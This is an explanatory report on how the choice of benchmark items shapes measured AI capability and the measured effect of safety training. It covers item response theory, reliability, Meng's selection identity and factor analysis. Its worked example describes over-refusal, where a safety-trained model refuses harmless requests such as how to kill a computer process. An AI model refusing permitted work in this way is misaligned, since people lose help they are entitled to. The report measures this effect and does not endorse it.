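# How the choice of test items changes measured AI capability and the measured effect of safety training

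## Items, scores, and how the choice of items enters a gain

An AI benchmark is a set of questions, prompts or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. There are benchmarks for mathematics, programming, medical and legal knowledge, and safety, which often means something like whether a model refuses to help with a crime. The published result is usually a single number per model, the average over all the questions. If someone drops fifty questions, adds fifty others or counts some of them double, a model's score can change even though the model hasn't, and two models ranked close together can swap places.

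Educational testers know this problem well, since a school exam also uses a small set of questions to represent a whole subject, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their tools. The problem is worse in AI because developers also run the same benchmark before and after further training and treat the difference in scores as the effect of that training. The choice of questions can change that difference too. This is true of any kind of training, but safety training has a further problem. People disagree about what safe behaviour is, so there is no agreed pool of questions to check a particular choice against.

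### Items and the response matrix

Testers call a single question, prompt or task an item. The results of an evaluation can be arranged in a table, called the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell records how that model did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online book on AI measurement, treats this matrix as the end product of every AI evaluation, however complicated the process. A cell may hold a pass or fail, or a number in between, such as the share of passes when the model answers the same item ten times.

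Real matrices vary a lot in shape. Stanford AIMS Lab's matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The one for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are real software bugs to fix, has 134 rows and 500 columns, and each row represents a model together with the software that lets it use tools. Some matrices are also incomplete. Only 88.8% of the cells in the LiveCodeBench matrix are filled, because the benchmark adds new programming-contest problems over time and older models were not tested on the newer ones. Two models' averages on such a benchmark can be based on different items even if nobody deliberately selected them.

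A model's score is the average along its row, which hides the differences between items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this reason that benchmark makers should publish the whole matrix. They plotted three items from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. On two of them, the models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than the weaker models, a pattern that nobody could have seen from the averages. The answer key may be wrong for those items, or the wording may be ambiguous.

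According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a benchmark designer decides which items to include and how to combine the responses into a score. Taking the plain average is still a choice about how to combine them, because it gives every item the same weight and so weights each topic by its number of items. If a safety suite has 400 items on cybercrime and 40 on self-harm, cybercrime counts ten times as much as self-harm, whether or not anyone thinks it is ten times as important.

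### Reliability and validity

People use those 440 items to learn about a model's reasoning ability, coding ability, or harmlessness, and few care about the items themselves. Such an attribute is called a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a tape measure gives a person's height directly, but nothing does the same for a model's capability. We have to infer the construct from the model's behaviour on items, and the inference can go wrong in two different ways.

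The measurement may be inconsistent. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when it is repeated on the same thing. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not accurate, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* points out. If its readings varied at random, it would be useless. In AI evaluation, random variation comes from small changes in prompt wording, randomness in the model's output, disagreement among judges, and the choice of items, since a benchmark of 200 coding problems is only one sample of all possible coding problems.

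In classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment, an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E, and reliability is the variance of T across models divided by the variance of X. A reliability of 1 means that all the differences between scores are real differences between models. The same test is less reliable for a group of nearly equal models than for a mixed group, because true differences account for a smaller share of the variance in their scores. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) presents classical test theory alongside two later frameworks, generalizability theory, which splits the error by its sources, and item response theory, which models each item separately.

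How uncertain a score is depends on what it is supposed to describe. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the benchmark could have contained different questions from that universe. When NIST applied the distinction to 22 language models, it found that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not on the wider universe of similar questions.

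A test can also be perfectly consistent but measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark with items taken from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions. Adding more items from the same site would make the score more precise but would not fix this problem.

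Jiang and colleagues found something like this hypothetical case in a real test. BabiQA includes a set of small deduction puzzles. For example, one might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the model must work out what Emily fears. The researchers sorted 1,000 of these items into three groups according to which models passed them, and puzzles with the same animal as their answer tended to fall in the same group. Some of the difference between models apparently came from a leaning towards certain animals as answers rather than from skill at deduction.

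The most direct way to check a test's validity is to compare its results with a criterion, an outcome outside the test such as how the model behaves in use. Good criteria are scarce, especially for safety. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes why a good test result cannot replace a criterion. Careful training may make a model safe and also make it pass a safety benchmark, but a developer who targets the benchmark directly can produce a model that passes without being safe. Benchmark makers in general also struggle to establish validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, calls for better practice in establishing validity and provides a checklist for doing so.

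### What a safety item takes for granted

Safety training is further training meant to reduce harmful or deceptive behaviour. In a common form, human raters or another model pick the better of two answers, and the training makes answers like it more likely. To find out whether the training worked, developers need items on which better behaviour earns a higher score, and these are harder to find for safety than for mathematics.

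The product of 7 and 8 is 56 whoever writes the test. If the answer key for a mathematics item is wrong, a competent person can show the author the error. A safety item contains a judgement about what a model should do. On many safety benchmarks the "correct" response is a refusal, as Stanford AIMS Lab observes, and somebody had to decide that refusing was correct.

Suppose that in one test item, a user says she is a nurse and asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. One author counts a clear answer as a pass, because the figure is on the leaflet in the box and a nurse needs it. Another counts a refusal as a pass, because the model cannot check who is asking. Neither has made an error that a better calculation would expose. If training makes the model refuse this question 30 percentage points more often, the item shows a 30-point loss under the first author's key and a 30-point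 gain under the second's. Where there is no fixed key, a judge has to read each answer and decide whether it passes, and judges can disagree too. Stanford AIMS Lab lists safety among the areas in which both human annotators and AI judges differ over the same response.

Even when everyone agrees on the key for every item, test designers must still decide which kinds of items to include and how many of each. The arithmetic part of that question has a precise answer.

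### From item gains to the gain

Take a suite of N items and one model, before and after training. For each item, subtract the score before from the score after, and call the result the item gain, g. The gain on the whole suite is the model's average score after training minus its average score before. Because the items are the same both times, this equals the average of the item gains:

gain on the full set = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

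Now let someone keep n of the items and drop the rest. Give every item a marker R, which is 1 if the item stays and 0 if it goes. The average of R over the full set is then the share of items selected, f = n/N. To get the gain on the selected items, add up the products R × g, in which dropped items count as zero, and divide by n. Dividing both the sum and n by N changes nothing, so

gain on the subset = average of (R × g) / f

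Subtract the gain on the full set, and bring both terms over f:

gain on the subset − gain on the full set = [average of (R × g) − f × average of g] / f

Since f is the average of R, the expression in square brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. That is the definition of a covariance, the usual measure of how far two quantities go up and down together. So

**gain on the subset − gain on the full set = Cov(R, g) / f**

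In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived this identity for opinion surveys, with people in place of items and answering the survey in place of selection. He traces the identity's core to a 1954 statistical result. The identity is exact and needs no assumptions about probability, so it holds whether the subset was picked by hand or drawn at random.

What it means is that item choice changes the measured gain exactly when selection is related to where the training had its effect. An evaluator may throw out nine items in ten, and if the tenth that remains has the same average gain as the rest, the result stays where it was. Meng also splits the difference into three factors, which make it easier to see what matters:

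difference = correlation of R and g × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of g

If training raises every item's score by the same amount, the standard deviation of g is zero and the choice of items cannot change the gain. If items respond very differently, even a modest correlation can change the gain substantially. The middle factor shrinks as the subset includes more of the suite and reaches zero when it includes every item.

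The identity also shows how a selection of items can distort scores without distorting gains. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* describes a mathematics benchmark with too much easy algebra, on which models score higher than they would on the problems people actually bring them. Substituting the score for the gain in the formula shows that scores are inflated because easier items were more likely to be selected. But if training had added five points to the score on every item, the benchmark would still show a gain of exactly five. Showing that a subset of items preserves models' scores therefore does not show that it preserves their gains, or vice versa.

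### An example with 100 items

To illustrate the sizes involved, this section uses an invented suite of 100 items of four kinds. The score on each item is the percentage of repeated runs in which the model gives the answer its authors wanted. Forty items are direct requests for harmful help. Twenty are contextual requests, which look harmless alone but are harmful given what came earlier in the conversation. The model passes both kinds by refusing. Another twenty are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and the model passes these by helping. The last twenty are questions that test whether the model tells the truth.

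After safety training, the model refuses direct requests far more often and contextual ones somewhat more often. It also refuses more harmless requests, a side effect known as over-refusal. Its truthfulness does not change.

| Kind of item | Gain per item | Full suite | Harmful requests only | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | +30 | 40 items | 40 items | 10 items |
| Contextual harmful requests | +10 | 20 items | 20 items | none |
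| Harmless requests | −20 | 20 items | none | 20 items |
| Truthfulness questions | 0 | 20 items | none | none |
| **Mean gain** | | **+10** | **+23.3** | **−3.3** |

Every column uses the same model and the same answers. On the full suite, the item gains add up to 1,200 + 200 − 400 + 0 = 1,000, an average gain of 10 points over 100 items. On the 60 harmful requests alone, they add up to 1,400, an average gain of 23.3 points. On ten of the direct requests and all twenty harmless ones, they add up to 300 − 400 = −100, and the training appears to have made the model worse by 3.3 points.

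The identity accounts for both departures from +10. For the harmful requests, the covariance between selection and item gain is 8 and the share selected is 0.6, so the departure is 8/0.6 = 13.3. For the mixed set, the covariance is −4 and the share is 0.3, so the departure is −4/0.3 = −13.3.

Choosing items at random would shift the gain much less. Suppose an evaluator who can run only 25 of the 100 items draws them at random. The gains from different draws centre on +10, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The size of this random sampling error can be calculated from the item gains, whose standard deviation is 19.0. Dividing by the square root of 25 gives 3.8, and a correction for drawing a quarter of a finite suite, √(75/99), reduces it to 3.3. (This leaves out response noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same item from run to run, which would increase the spread.)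 About 95 draws in 100 should give a gain between roughly +3.5 and +16.5, so one evaluator could well report +6 and another +14 even if both drew their items fairly.

The gains on the two hand-picked sets differ from the full-suite gain by far more than random selection would typically produce. Gains on random draws of 60 items would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, and the gain on the 60 harmful requests is more than eight standard deviations above the full-suite gain. The gain on the mixed set of 30 is more than four standard deviations below it, using the standard deviation for random draws of 30. In terms of Meng's three factors, random selection keeps the correlation between an item's selection and its gain close to zero, typically within about 0.1 in a suite of 100. The correlation is 0.86 for the harmful requests and −0.46 for the mixed set.

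The remedies for random error don't help here either. If the suite were ten times as large, in the same proportions, and a quarter of it were drawn at random, the standard deviation would fall from 3.3 points to about 1. But the harmful requests, now 600 of them, would still show +23.3. Running them again would produce the same figure, so the result is highly reliable. A narrow margin of error around it would be correct for harmful requests but badly misleading for the suite as a whole. The same problem affects large surveys. From a study of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between being willing to report a vote for Donald Trump and intending to cast one. He calculated that even with a correlation that small, answers from some 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a properly random sample of 400.

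An evaluator can sometimes undo the effect of a selection by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, the standard method that Stanford AIMS Lab describes. If the ten direct requests in the mixed set were drawn at random from the forty, each had a one in four chance of selection and should count four times. The harmless requests were all included, so each counts once. The weighted gain is then (1,200 − 400)/60 = +13.3, which reverses the sign again. This gain covers only the direct and harmless requests. Weighting cannot correct for the omission of the contextual requests and the truthfulness questions, because they had no chance of selection.

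All of this treats the full suite's gain as the one to recover, but the example gives no reason for that except that the suite came first. If the suite had included forty harmless requests instead of twenty, the full gain would have been +5. If it had left out truthfulness, as a separate matter from harm, the gain would have been +12.5. Adding a hundred old items that the model already passed every time and still passes would have halved the gain to +5. Old items of this kind do stay in use. RealToxicityPrompts, a test for toxic language, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, according to Jiang and colleagues, and safety researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

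If we treat the 100 items as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, which is the wider universe in NIST's sense, the gain of +10 has a standard error of about 1.9 points. "Similar" here means the same four kinds of item in the same proportions, so the standard error covers the variation from sampling items within that mix but not the effect of changing the mix.

The items in an arithmetic test can be checked against a syllabus that shows what pupils are supposed to have learned, but a safety test has no equivalent. Someone worried that models will help criminals has a good reason to look only at the harmful requests. A hospital whose staff keep running into needless refusals has a reason to weight the harmless requests heavily. There was presumably also a reason for the suite's mix of all four kinds. Each of the three averages (+10, +23.3 and −3.3) is correct for its items,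 so correctness alone can't determine which one is "the" safety gain.

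## Item response theory: estimating items and models together

In the invented suite, training had a different effect on each kind of request, so the average gain depended on the mix. Gains can also differ between items when training changes only one thing about a model. For example, a model that gets better at arithmetic may improve little on two-digit sums, because it already got nearly all of them right, but improve more on long division. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for separating a test-taker's ability from the properties of the items. Testers use it to score people, check a test and link two tests, according to *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field.

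### The two-parameter logistic model

A common version is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the chance that an AI model passes an item as

**P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))**

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty therefore has an even chance of passing. As ability rises above that point, the chance rises towards 1, and it rises faster when a is large. If a is close to zero, weak and strong models have almost the same chance of passing.

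In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks, counting each safe response as a pass. A high θ on such a test means the model tends to give the answers the benchmark rewards, which makes "ability" an awkward name for θ. If the benchmark rewards refusal, a model that refuses everything will have a very high θ.

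The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* derives two consequences. The number of items a model passed contains everything the responses can tell us about its ability, so it doesn't matter which items they were. And the gap between two models is the same on every item, provided we measure it in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). The three-parameter version goes the other way and adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

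P(pass) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, c might be about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

In the 2PL, a pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a. Suppose a test has four items, all with b = 0, two with a = 1 and two with a = 2. One model passes only the two items with a = 2, and another passes only the two with a = 1. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are +0.42 and −0.42. Jo and Wilson (2025) warn in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that people can easily misread such results, because average accuracy and IRT ability are different definitions of capability.

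*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these versions on eight safety benchmarks, with roughly 170 models each. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the one-parameter version on all eight. By AIC, a common criterion for comparing models, adding a guessing floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, perhaps because the AI judge there was lenient on some items. But by BIC, which penalizes each extra parameter more heavily, the one-parameter version did better on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. This result would also be expected if items differ in discrimination but 170 models are too few to estimate each item's discrimination precisely.

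### From a response matrix to an ability

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly. The analyst has only the response matrix and must work back from it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 192 chat models and 5,255 items. They recorded a 1 when a model gave the response the benchmark rewards and a 0 otherwise. Items that every model passed or every model failed give no information about how the models differ, so they dropped these, along with unanswered items, and kept 5,067.

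The analyst next fits the abilities and item parameters jointly, looking for the values that make the observed matrix most probable. For any trial values, the 2PL gives a probability for every cell of the matrix, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole matrix. The estimates of item difficulty and model ability depend on each other, so *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) alternates between the items and the models. It starts from rough values, holds the items fixed while finding the best ability for each model, then holds the abilities fixed while finding the best a and b for each item, and repeats until the values settle.

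Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used another standard method, marginal maximum likelihood. For convenience, it treats the models' abilities as draws from a bell curve, then averages over them so that the item parameters can be estimated before any individual model's ability. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, refitted 504 sets of human test data with a more flexible curve and found some skewed, heavy-tailed or multi-peaked distributions. Reliability usually changed little when Lee held the item estimates fixed, but in some data sets it changed more when Lee refitted everything.

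Analysts also have to choose the scale's origin and unit, because the data don't determine them. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves every probability unchanged, since only the difference θ − b matters. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A gain of 1 then means one standard deviation of ability in the calibration pool, so the same training would show a smaller gain if the pool's models varied more in ability.

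Many analysts also add priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards more typical ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, which combines difficulty and discrimination.

Finally, with the item parameters fixed, they found the most probable ability for each model given its responses and a standard bell-curve prior. In the four-item example, this prior would shrink the estimates from ±0.42 to ±0.29. A long test has enough data to make this effect negligible, but on a short test the prior tends to shrink estimated gains as well as estimated abilities. This method can place two models on the same ability scale even if they answered different items.

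### Equal changes in ability, unequal changes in score

Suppose training raises a model's ability, θ, from 0 to 1 and does nothing else. The table below gives the 2PL results for three kinds of item. Its last column measures how informative each item is about a model at θ = 0.

| Item | a | b | Pass rate at θ = 0 | Pass rate at θ = 1 | Gain in points | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
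| Easy | 1 | −3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | +3 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | +23 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 2 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | +46 | 0.79 |

For the same change in the same model, a benchmark of easy items would show a gain of 3 points and a benchmark of sharp items would show a gain of 46. On the log-odds scale, the easy item went from 3 to 4 and the medium item from 0 to 1. These steps are equal, but the medium item gained more percentage points because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top. The sharp item went from −1 to +1, a step twice as long, because its discrimination multiplies the change in ability. Since gains depend on difficulty and discrimination, selecting items by either property is likely to create the correlation between selection and item gains that appears in Meng's identity.

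The choice of items can even reverse which of two developers' training appears to work better. Suppose training raises each model's ability by exactly one unit, from 0 to 1 for model A and from 3 to 4 for model B. On medium items, A gains 23 points and B gains 3, but on hard items with a = 1 and b = 3.5, A gains 5 and B gains 24.

This scale effect cannot turn a rise in ability into an expected drop in score if every item has a positive discrimination, because the rise then increases the expected score on every item. The invented suite's shift from +10 to −3.3 must therefore have another cause, such as a second ability or a change in the items' own properties.

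An evaluator who estimates θ before and after training would find the same gain of 1 with the easy, medium or sharp items, apart from random error. The ability scale removes the dependence on items only if the 2PL holds. It also spreads out models with near-perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, with abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability, even though the difference in their scores is only 42 responses out of 1,000 (43 unsafe responses versus 1). One more unsafe response from the better model would double its failures and noticeably lower its estimated ability.

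### Fisher information

How much a response tells us about ability has a standard measure, Fisher information. For the 2PL it is

**I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)**

where P is the model's chance of passing. The formula comes from asking how fast the log-probability of a response changes as we vary θ. The rate is a × (x − P), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Information is the variance of that rate, and since a pass-or-fail outcome has variance P(1 − P), the result is a²P(1 − P).

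The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, giving the model an even chance of passing. It falls to about 0.01 when the model passes 99% of the time, so we learn little from a response we could have predicted. Information also depends on the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the information for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

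If a model's responses are independent given its ability, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a standard error of 0.3 as one possible stopping point for testing. A model at θ = 0 would need 15 sharp items, 45 medium ones or 246 easy ones to reach it. Designers of short tests therefore look for discriminating items with difficulty near the model's ability. Pass rates on such items also change most when ability changes, so raw gains will tend to be larger on a set chosen for its information than on the full benchmark.

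### What has to hold

A single ability must account for whatever the items have in common. A single ability is not enough if some models are good at mathematics and weak at programming while others are the reverse, because no single ranking of models then fits every item. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the 57 subjects of MMLU separately for this reason. The largest common component still varied by subject, accounting for about 64% of the variation across items in high school psychology and 26% in abstract algebra.

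Responses must also be independent given ability, a condition called local independence. Once we know how able a model is, learning that it passed one item should not change our estimate of its chance on another. Stanford AIMS Lab gives several questions about the same reading passage as a typical violation. A safety benchmark with fifty requests built from one template could have the same problem, since a model that has learned to refuse the template will refuse most of them. The formula would treat the fifty items as far more informative than they are, and the standard error would be too small.

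In item response theory, the chance of passing must rise with ability on every item. Stronger models did worse on the two MMLU items that Jiang and colleagues plotted, which breaks this rule. A wrong answer key can cause this pattern, but so can an item that measures something where more isn't always better.

Finally, each item must have the same parameters for every group of models. If it doesn't, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that two groups, such as two model families, have different chances of passing it even when matched on ability. Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' estimated ability on MMLU's high school government questions against the average probability the models gave to the correct answers, and the points fell into separate curved bands. Models derived from Mistral made up most of one band. Families of equal estimated ability evidently did well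 on different items, though the plot doesn't show which ones.

For safety training, the groups to compare are the same model before and after training. If ability rises from 0 to 1 and the medium item keeps its parameters (a = 1, b = 0), the pass rate rises from 50% to 73%. If the training data also contained close copies of this item, so that its difficulty for the trained model dropped to −2, the pass rate would rise to 95%. Of that 45-point gain, 22 points would come from the drop in this item's difficulty.

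Matching on ability is also difficult because we have to estimate ability from items that are themselves free of DIF. Suppose a test has 50 harmful requests and 50 truthfulness questions, all with a = 1. After training, the log-odds of passing rise by 1 on every harmful request and do not change on any truthfulness question. An analyst who treats the truthfulness questions as unchanged will conclude that ability stayed the same and the harmful requests became easier by 1. An analyst who treats the harmful requests as unchanged will conclude that ability rose by 1 and the truthfulness questions became harder by 1. Both interpretations fit the responses equally well because the formula depends only on θ − b. The measured gain in ability is therefore independent of the choice of items if all items shifted together, but otherwise it depends on which items the analyst treats as unchanged.

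AI researchers can test some of these conditions more directly than educational testers can. They can ask a model the same question many times in separate sessions to estimate its chance of passing, whereas a person would remember the question. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes using such estimates to check whether ability and difficulty combine as the Rasch model requires. It warns that deleting enough items can almost always make the rest pass this check, even if the data are noise.

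### Traits that a model can have too much of

More mathematical ability doesn't make anyone worse at mathematics. More caution can make a model worse at answering a nurse's question about painkillers. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call tendencies of this kind propensities and replace the 2PL's ever-rising curve with a hill. Each item has a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and a model does best when its propensity θ lies between them:

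P(pass) = A × σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ))

The first logistic term lowers the chance of passing when there is too little of the trait, and the second lowers it when there is too much. If r is half the distance between the limits, setting a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the sides of the curve steeper for narrow intervals, and setting A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes its peak exactly 1. The chance of passing at either limit is then about one half. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary 2PL. Psychologists have long used similar hill-shaped curves, called unfolding models, to measure attitudes.

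One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. On a scale of risk aversion, the item's limits are −3 and 1. With a = 1, the formula gives a pass rate of 100% at θ = −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. Training that makes a reckless model more careful raises its score on this item, but the same change in a moderately careful model lowers its score. A change in one trait can therefore raise scores on some items and lower them on others, unlike the scale effect in the 2PL. Scores on the invented suite's harmful and harmless requests could behave like this if both depended on a general tendency to refuse.

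Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 use them to assign each item an interval, rather than estimating its limits from a pool of models. The results therefore depend on the rubric and GPT-4.1's judgement, but not on which other models took the test. To test the method, they used system prompts to push twelve models towards either extreme in seven steps. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, although Nemo's measured introversion barely followed it (0.12).

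The propensity annotations also slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. The predictor's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen. On new items from benchmarks it had seen, the rise was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments shifted propensities with prompts rather than safety training, so they show that the formula can track a deliberate shift, but not how well it describes the effects of training. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to a general set of propensities with its own item banks.

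### Few models, many items

AI researchers usually have few models and many items, whereas a school examination board may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. Having so few models makes the item estimates less reliable. If the five weakest of ten models fail an item and the five strongest pass it, a steeper curve between the two groups always fits the responses better, and a vertical step fits them perfectly, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of an item that is far too easy or too hard for the pool drifts towards minus or plus infinity. Both problems are more common when the pool of models is small.

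Even well-behaved estimates improve slowly as models are added. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. Testing the same model again reduces the noise in its responses but doesn't add a new model to the sample. Closely related models probably also add less than unrelated ones would. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

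They tested how reliable their estimates were by randomly splitting the models into two halves and fitting the 2PL separately to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. When the highest estimates are picked from hundreds, many are high by luck, which does not carry over to new models. With priors on the item parameters, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

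An overestimated discrimination can inflate predicted gains. Suppose an item's discrimination seems to be 4 but is only 28% of that, about 1.1. If a model's ability rises from half a unit below the item's difficulty to half a unit above, the predicted gain in its probability of answering correctly is 76 percentage points with the first value and 27 with the second.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It estimated item difficulties from only 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and the difficulties stayed stable. But any two of those fits share at least ten models, whereas the two halves in the other experiment share none. The check also covers only difficulty, while the worst instability that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found was in discrimination.

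Items can have an estimated discrimination of zero even when the pool of models is large. Takayama and Shimizu had more than 6,500 model entries for MMLU, and they still found this for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items. When discrimination is close to zero, the difficulty estimate means little, because the curve is nearly flat and may cross 50% at an ability level far beyond that of any real model.

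### Using probabilities instead of passes

A small pool of items can yield more information if the scoring records more than a pass or a fail. On a multiple-choice item, a language model assigns a probability to each option. Pass/fail scoring gives the same result to a model that assigns the correct option 55% and one that assigns it 95%. Takayama and Shimizu extended the 2PL so that the matrix can hold the probability of the correct option in place of a 1 or a 0, alongside ordinary passes and fails.

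In the simulations, starting from 100 models with pass-or-fail responses, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the precision of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail responses. But adding pass-or-fail models to a pool that already had probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the procedure gave the noisier responses equal weight.

The simulations gave both formats the same expected value, which may not hold in real evaluations. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with pass-or-fail records from HELM, another public evaluation project. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to receive higher ability estimates from the HELM records. Much of the difference probably comes from the format. A model that gives the right option a probability of 60% will always choose it when it must give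 its most likely answer, so it scores 1 in the pass-or-fail format and 0.6 in the probability format. When the researchers converted the leaderboard's probabilities into single choices, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's, although differences remained for particular models and subjects.

A developer who scored a model by probabilities before training and by single answers afterwards could therefore find a gain in ability where none occurred. Scoring by probabilities is also of limited use in safety testing, because some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities and a refusal written in free text has no list of options to compare. An evaluator can instead sample several answers to each request and record the share that passes. This makes each cell of the matrix more precise, but the number of models is still small.

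## Factor analysis: how many abilities a set of tests contains

The basic forms of item response theory assume that a single ability explains whatever the items have in common. Factor analysis is a family of methods for checking that assumption. The analyst looks at which test scores rise and fall together across models and tries to explain the pattern with a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. Psychologists began this work more than a century ago, while debating whether people have one general intelligence or several separate abilities.

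The number of factors affects how we should interpret a gain, because training can raise one ability and lower another. But the factors an analyst finds also depend on the choice of tests.

### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts with the correlation between every pair of tests across the models in the calibration pool. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed an eight-by-eight table of these correlations from the abilities they had estimated on eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

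The next step, extraction, is to find loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over all the factors. Two tests that both load 0.9 on one factor and 0 on the others should correlate at 0.81. The minimum-residual method, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, picks the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations. Factor analysis treats the variance a test doesn't share with the others as specific to that test or as error. Principal component analysis, a related technique, finds the weighted combinations of tests with the most variance, without separating shared variance from the rest.

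Adding factors always improves the match, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. One rule, parallel analysis, uses eigenvalues, which measure the variance along each dimension, with each test contributing 1 to the total. The analyst generates random data with the same number of AI models and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalue of the same rank in the random data. The analyst can also use fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors fit the data than an assumption that the tests are uncorrelated, and by convention should be at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the factor model's complexity, and should be at most about 0.06.

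One factor explained 47% of the variance on the eight safety benchmarks but fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% but had a CFI of only 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. Parallel analysis with 1,000 random data sets also indicated three factors, although a version based on principal components indicated two. The number of factors can therefore depend on the procedure even when the tests and models stay the same.

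Even after the analyst chooses the number of factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Suppose a suite has three refusal tests, which correlate at 0.8 with one another, and two truthfulness tests, which correlate at 0.6. The refusal tests don't correlate with the truthfulness tests. In one solution, the refusal tests load 0.89 on the first factor, the truthfulness tests load 0.77 on the second, and all other loadings are zero. In another, all five tests load positively on the first factor (0.63 for refusal and 0.55 for truthfulness), while on the second the refusal tests load 0.63 and the truthfulness tests −0.55. Both solutions reproduce every correlation exactly. An analyst who saw only the second could conclude that there is a general safety factor, even though the refusal and truthfulness tests are uncorrelated.

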